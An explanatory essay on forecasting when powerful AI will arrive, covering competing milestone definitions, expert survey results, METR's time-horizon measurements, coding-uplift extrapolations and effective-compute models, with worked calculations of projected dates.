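# When Powerful AI Might Arrive, Whether Today's Methods Are Enough, and How to Weigh the Risks

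## What counts as powerful AI, and choosing the event to forecast

Powerful AI is a general label for artificial intelligence that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI companies publish these estimates, and governments, investors and charities use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

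Published forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2116. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common name for the event, but nearly every group that forecasts it has its own definition. Forecasters therefore have to choose a specific event before they estimate a date.

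### How leading systems work in late 2026

The leading systems are large neural networks, which are programs containing a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous quantity of text, code and images to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the values slightly to make similar errors less likely. A network that gets good at this has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, but at this point it only continues documents.

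Reinforcement learning makes the system useful. The system attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing broken software. A grader (a person, another AI model or an automatic test) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more common. This works best where results are easy to check, as in coding and mathematics.

Computing power also helps after training. A system can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best, and its results tend to improve as it uses more computing power. Developers also wrap the model in software that lets it act. An agent is a model running in a loop. The model issues a command, such as to run a program or open a file, the software carries it out and returns the output, and the model issues the next command. The loop can continue for hours or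 days, and several agents can split a job between them.

Such systems write and repair large programs, find security flaws and do original mathematics with little supervision, though their abilities remain uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also mentions the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system, each of which could give someone with an ordinary account greater control of the machine.

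### Enlarging today's methods, or adding to them

People arguing over whether "today's AI" leads to powerful AI often confuse two questions. The first is whether developers can build powerful AI by scaling up the methods above, with more computing power, more data, longer reinforcement learning and more agents. The second is whether those methods would be enough with a fundamental addition, meaning an ability or training method that today's systems lack and that more computing power alone would not provide. A common candidate is the ability of systems to learn from experience after training and retain what they learn. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists it in *AI Futures Model* (2025) with common sense and original thinking as things the current approach might be missing.

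Even if enlarging today's neural networks won't produce powerful AI, enlarging them and adding new methods might. If a critic proved that bigger networks will never learn on the job, we would have good reason to expect an extra step, but that step might take eighteen months or thirty years. Early forecasts allowed for such steps. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that AI might transform the world within twenty years. He had in mind deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar breadth.

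The line between today's methods and additions to them also moves. Training models to reason at length before answering was an addition to pretraining when it spread in 2024 and 2025, and by late 2026 it is standard. Not every improvement counts as an addition. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes that accumulated, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. "Transformative AI built from today's methods plus additions" therefore covers a wide range of possibilities, from adding one missing memory mechanism to adopting a new training method that keeps today's networks only as a component.

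### The main milestones

Transformative AI is the loosest of the terms in use. Karnofsky's short definition is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer one, which AI can satisfy by any of three routes:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
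- AI could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition directly.

AI can qualify without being conscious or having many human abilities, but its effect must be huge. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked, later published a note just to distinguish its meaning from everyday talk of "transformative technologies". The drawback for a forecaster is that revolutions have no exact start date. The test of jobs and wages comes closest to something a statistician could check.

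Grace and colleagues define the survey milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. "Every task" includes physical work, so an AI that outperforms every lawyer and physicist but cannot wire a house would not qualify. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

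Other researchers use "HLMI" for easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey in which one group of respondents saw Grace and colleagues' definition and another saw a less demanding one, machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older definition, which Karnofsky also quotes, requires only that AI carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A reader who sees "HLMI by 2047" needs to know which definition the respondents were given.

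Full automation of labour replaces tasks with occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, or nearly, so the gap of about seventy years from HLMI is odd, and differences in how the questions ran may account for much of it. Here too the instruction was to consider feasibility only, which is easy to forget. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording had ruled out. (Language models drafted most of that report, with RAND's researchers directing and checking, so its summaries of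 other people's definitions deserve a second look.)

The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This requires mastery of software engineering at an AI company, but not the judgement to decide which experiments are worth running or any skill outside software.

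Top-expert-dominating AI, near the other end of the project's scale, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition excludes manual work and has no requirements about price or public access. "AGI" in the project's charts refers to this level.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, means something else by AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires the system to be on sale. It must also beat a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The event counts as having occurred once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. A footnote in the same article describes the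 milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar on skill.

| Milestone | Manual work included? | Cost condition | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Depends on the route | About human cost, on the jobs route only | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Cheaper than people | Human workers, every task |
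| Full automation of labour | Yes | Cheaper than people | Human workers, every occupation |
| Automated Coder | No | None stated | A leading AI company's software engineers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | None stated | Top experts, virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI, expert panel's version | No | At most five times human cost | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 |

These milestones have no fixed order. An AI on sale that did all office work superbly at twice the price of human staff would meet the expert panel's definition of AGI but not the definition of HLMI. An unreleased system that outperformed every living expert would be top-expert-dominating AI, but the panel could not yet count it as AGI.

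### The capability exists, people deploy it, society changes

The most useful part of the RAND report is its distinction between three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

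A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no large effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Suppose a company has a system in 2030 that can do most office work, and sells a version in 2031. Over the following decade, insurers, hospitals and ministries rewrite their procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain their staff. Employment statistics first show a large break in 2045. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the transformation, so many public disagreements may be between people who are forecasting different events.

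Forecasters disagree about how much time will pass between the stages. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, one forecaster defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the day AI actually does half of them. He puts a 50% chance on a gap of under ten years and 25% on under three. If the capable AI arrived in 2030, there would then be a 50% chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2040.

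The right stage to forecast depends on the decision being made. A ministry planning for unemployment will get some warning from the labour market. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to forecast when the capability will first exist, because it can do damage before it is widely used. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

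### Why uneven systems matter early

All the broad definitions share a weakness, because AI can't meet them until its slowest-improving ability catches up. AI improves unevenly, so it can be far better than people in one field and clumsy in another, and a large effect may need only the first. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2016, giving the example of systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while remaining worse than people at many other things.

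AI research is the case that forecasters study most. The AI Futures Project breaks its automation into steps. Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments much faster, but people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, a skill the project calls research taste. When AI matches the best human researcher at that too, it can run the whole process without people. Its research then produces better AI, which does better research in turn. None of these steps requires a system that can fix a boiler or comfort a patient, though later systems might learn such things quickly. If forecasters choose HLMI as their event, the most consequential part of this process could be over before the event occurs.

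The loop may also stall. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a company has only so much computing power for experiments, however many AI researchers it runs. The project's own simulations range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power is available. The argument also depends heavily on converting skill at AI research into skill at everything else, and the project concedes that its conversion is very rough.

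The case for early danger is firmer because it doesn't depend on a loop. The AI that found those flaws in Linux also drafted patches for them, but an attacker could use the same skill to break in, and the damage would not depend on what else the system could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore written safety policies that tighten precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, whether or not it counts as AGI.

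### Where the fifteen-to-twenty-year horizon comes from

Much of the discussion of AI risk uses a window of fifteen or twenty years, which comes partly from a post Karnofsky wrote in May 2016. He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. The estimate rested mainly on long conversations with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. They had tried to list the core unsolved problems in AI, and the list did not look especially long or hopeless. Karnofsky admitted that the advisers were friends rather than a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check the conversations. For comparison, he put the probability that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the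 same period at 5% or less.

The window was twenty years long for a practical reason, not because anything about the technology pointed to 2036. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, he explained that twenty years counts as urgent for a philanthropist because a charity that wants to help build a research field needs about that long to see results.

In 2021, *AI Timelines*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, again used 2036 as a deadline, which was then fifteen years away. It gave a more than 10% chance by that date, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds this century. Anyone who repeats "10% within fifteen years" at the end of 2026 moves the deadline to 2041 but keeps a probability meant for the period ending in 2036. The 10% was also a minimum, not Karnofsky's best guess.

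### Reading the probabilities

A cumulative probability is the chance that something happens by a given date, so it can't fall as the date moves later. The median is the date at which this probability reaches 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption comes true.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results from April and May 2026 show why the last of these matters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Headlines tend to pick up "AGI by 2050" and drop the assumption. To put it back, multiply each figure by 80%:

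| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The first column of percentages is the institute's, and the second is calculated from it. The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises in a straight line. The median has moved by about seven years, although nobody has changed their forecast. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to separate questions, and no single expert necessarily holds this exact view. The table also shows that a forecaster with a median in the 2050s can still see a one-in-five chance before 2040, which the median alone would hide.

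### A checklist for a forecastable milestone

A vague forecast can be made testable by specifying the event and a deadline. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI, with abilities to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Late that year Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the prediction very unlikely to come true and set out what would prove it wrong. The minimum was an AI that can carry out AI research with virtually no human help, and the deadline was the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no clear probability, so the piece assumed about 50%. It also worked backwards to earlier signs, such as research engineers working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, so that people could check whether progress was on course before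 the deadline.

Besides a date and a probability, a usable milestone needs an answer to each of these:

1. What must the AI do, how well, and compared with whom? "Human-level" is no answer. "Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on 90% of the tasks" is one.
2. What may it cost? A system that does a job for a thousand times the wage has shown that the job is possible and will displace hardly anyone.
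3. Who decides that it has happened? A panel vote is public. Whether a company would give up its engineers before its AI is something only the company knows, and it may have reasons to keep quiet or to boast.
4. Which stage does the date refer to: the capability existing, people deploying it, or society changing?
5. What does the forecast assume about governments? The AI Futures Project found in 2026 that it had never settled this, and that some of its forecasters had been leaving political slowdowns out while its documents implied that they were in. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks governments may well step in should expect the real dates to fall later.

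## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

The simplest way to predict when AI will reach a milestone is to measure how capable AI systems have been so far and extend the trend to see when it reaches the level the milestone requires. This doesn't require a theory of why AI improves, but it does require a measure that has grown at a fairly steady rate and some idea of what value would count as reaching the milestone. Choosing that value is usually harder than finding a measure with a steady trend.

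The measurement forecasters use most is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A computer can score every task.

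The researchers then timed professionals on the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, running as an agent with tools, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the fall:

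probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. How steeply success falls as tasks get longer depends on β. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon should succeed 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as that horizon.

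Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,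 and had mixed results on the rest.

### Version 1.1 and the figures of late 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The new mix raised the horizons of some recent models and lowered those of older ones, which steepened the recent trend even though the models hadn't changed. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

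The models of 2026 became too capable for this version to measure reliably as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

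| Period and version | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 6.8 months |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 2.9 months |
| Recent models, November 2026 update | About 3.6 months |

### From hours to a month and a year

The time needed to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, where the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting value. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. The targets below are a work-month of 167 hours, the figure that Kwa and colleagues use, and a conventional work-year of 2,000 hours. The rounded doubling times are 4.5 months, which is close to the trend since 2023, and 7 months, which is the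 long-run trend.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 4 hours | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 5.4 | 24 months: April 2028 | 38 months: June 2029 |
| Work-year | 9.0 | 40 months: August 2029 | 63 months: July 2031 |

The dates depend less on the starting value than on the doubling time, which alone moves the work-year date by almost two years. Starting from three hours instead of four delays every date by only two or three months, moving the earliest to mid-2028 and the latest to autumn 2031. An error in the starting value by a factor of 2.3 would shift the dates by five months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

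The forecast also depends on the success rate required. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, reaching a work-month at that rate would take about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in summer 2027. The same chart can therefore produce forecasts that AI will do month-long projects by 2027 or by 2029.

### Extending coding uplift

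For the Automated Coder milestone, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the benefit from AI is uplift minus 1. The simple method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that this benefit doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

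In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that the current uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. He put the doubling time of the benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, at 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the benefit 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. A target uplift of 32, the median in the project's full model, would add three and a half months.

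The present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it are far apart. The first and last rows below keep Kokotajlo's other two values and change only the present uplift:

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from METR's trial | 6.57 | After 33 months: May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | After 21 months: May 2028 |
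| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.66 | After 13 months: September 2027 |

METR ran a trial that randomly assigned which tasks programmers did with AI and which without, then compared the times. It found that AI sped them up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, staff estimated that AI sped them up by a factor of 4 on average.

METR thinks its own figure is too low, because programmers who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably give figures that are too high. The two groups also differ, since staff at an AI company can use the newest models, sometimes before release, and have had time to rebuild their habits around them. A trial compares times on set tasks, while survey respondents may count all the extra work AI let them take on, including things they wouldn't have bothered to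 do by hand.

Surveys also suggest very fast growth. Survey answers at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over working without AI doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Answers have remained high. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's November investigation of Anthropic found that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Treating that figure as coding uplift would put the Automated Coder four months away, so the method's forecast can depend heavily on a casual answer.

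A better survey question asks what people would give up to keep their AI tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed by the company would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, the uplift is about 1.7. That is close to Kokotajlo's 2, although the 1.7 covers research as a whole, not just coding. The question also resembles the definition of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.

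### Revenue, a general index and prediction error

In its third method, the project plots the leading AI developer's annual revenue against a general score of AI capability, extends the relationship, and guesses what a company's annual revenue would be when it had just built an Automated Coder. Customers' payments are some evidence that a system is useful outside a test, but the forecast date depends mostly on the guessed revenue. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is within the range the project expects, a guess ten times higher makes the date 15 months later. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

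All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three by judgement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

The general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It puts results from many tests on one scale, using a statistical model that estimates how hard each test is and how able each AI system is. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. A single score can hide differences between skills. Astra led overall but was three points behind Fable on software engineering.

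Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Points are hard to interpret on their own, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 means one every 3.7, close to METR's recent rates. The index is a useful check because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks alone, but most of its tests, like METR's tasks, have answers that a computer can mark.

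Pretraining loss is less closely tied to any practical ability. It measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Loss can keep measuring progress after models have passed every task in a fixed set. Forecasters can use it to check whether progress is speeding up, but not to predict when a milestone will arrive, because there is no agreed level of loss at which a system becomes an Automated Coder.

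### Which horizon would amount to powerful AI?

We can't work out from the arithmetic whether powerful AI needs a horizon of a month, a year or a career. A month is long enough to write a substantial piece of software, but an engineer who has spent five years on a system knows things that no month-long task tests, such as why an earlier design failed. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, which is one reason it turned to uplift. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds 15 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one.

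The forecast also depends on whose month of work the AI has to match. METR bases its task times on people who are new to the project, as a recent hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the AI's success matched what the contractors' times would predict. So to match the maintainers on jobs that take them a month, an AI would need a horizon of 5 to 18 months on METR's scale. That adds 10 to 19 months to the wait at the fast rate, and 16 to 29 at the slow one.

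### Exponential growth, or something faster

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR tested other curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. This supports the simple extrapolation, but two curves can look alike over six years and then diverge quickly.

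Growth could be faster than exponential if AI speeds up its own development, or if someone who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a twelve-month one. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4 hours in April 2026, the horizon reaches a work-year in July 2028, about 13 months earlier than with steady doubling. It becomes infinite by January 2030, because the doubling times add up to only 45 months. The 10% is illustrative and would be hard to distinguish from zero using the data so far.

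There is also a case for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that horizons had been growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' computing power that its share can no longer grow many times over. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

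Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the way METR measures task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024.

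However, they kept up the pace afterwards. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled every 3.4 months, all of it beyond the easy stretch. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 4.7 months. The long-run rate of one doubling every seven months now looks too slow to describe recent progress, though it may still describe future progress.

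### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could tell that the model had improved, but METR had little data for setting an upper limit on its 50% point.

Small changes in the analysis can noticeably alter the results for recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The figures for how long tasks take people are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

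ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Forecasters can therefore trust the trend's slope more than its latest point. However, ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the slope wrong as well.

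In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart only at 50% success, and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason to extrapolate the 80% horizon, but METR would need many more tasks to measure the 99% horizon reliably, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement, and AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain and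 comes from a single contest, so it will be some time before anyone can extend a trend from this measure.

### Software tasks and other work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, few have a penalty for mistakes, and most don't limit resources. He also considers the sample of people too small and too closely connected to METR to represent programmers in general.

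Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. If that holds for ordinary work, the chart exaggerates how capable AI is now but not how fast it is improving, and the milestones come later by a fixed number of doublings. METR later found exponential growth in other fields too, from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

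Judgement may be a harder case, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included some judgement tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

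The best evidence about ordinary research work comes from OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In one breakdown, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

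Fitting METR's curve to each pair of results, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a rough 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, though this figure lies well outside the range of the two results. Agents finished many more of the long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones. Researchers may also have given them harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

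Naam's own estimates of the 80% horizon on real work are similar, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on standard tests are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap is probably because newcomers take longer than experts to do the same work, but Kwa and colleagues found that they take only 5 to 18 times longer.

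If the calculation starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 instead of 4 hours in April, AI systems reach a work-month at 80% success in spring 2030 at the fast rate and in spring 2032 at the slow one, two to three years later than in the first calculation. Even these dates assume that the 80% horizon on real work will start doubling as quickly as it does on METR's tasks, which it didn't do at OpenAI between March and October.

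## Modelling computing power, software progress and automated research

Extending a trend line assumes that the causes of past progress will keep growing as they have. The forecast will be too early if AI companies run short of chips, and too late if AI starts to do much of the research. A causal model represents these causes separately, so a forecaster can change one and see how much the predicted date changes. But it requires estimating more numbers, and nobody has measured some of the most important ones.

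### Effective compute

Most of these models use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better software:

effective compute = training computation × software efficiency

Suppose new training methods let a developer match last year's best model with a sixth of the computation. Software efficiency has then grown sixfold. If the developer also uses four times as much computation, effective compute has grown 24-fold. Forecasters usually count this growth in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, because these can be added:

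years to go = orders of magnitude to go / (log₁₀ of yearly growth in computation + log₁₀ of yearly growth in software efficiency)

The table applies the formula to a goal four orders of magnitude away, meaning 10,000 times today's effective compute. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Computation, per year | Software efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
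| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 2.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold | 3.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 36-fold | 90-fold | 2.0 years |

In the last row, software progress runs at twice its old pace, so a sixfold gain takes six months and a 36-fold gain takes a year. The slowdown in computing causes a delay of about six months, which the faster software progress more than offsets.

The answer also depends on how far away the goal is. If it were six orders of magnitude away, the time in the first row would be 4.3 years. Effective compute is also less precise than it looks in the formula, because the claim that new software needs a sixth of the computation for "the same capability" depends on how capability is measured. The AI Futures Project adds that a single figure for training computation is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

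### From the brain to benchmarks

For decades, the human brain was the best available guide to how much computation powerful AI would need. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She converted expected improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computation, and her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. In 2022 she revised her median to about 2040.

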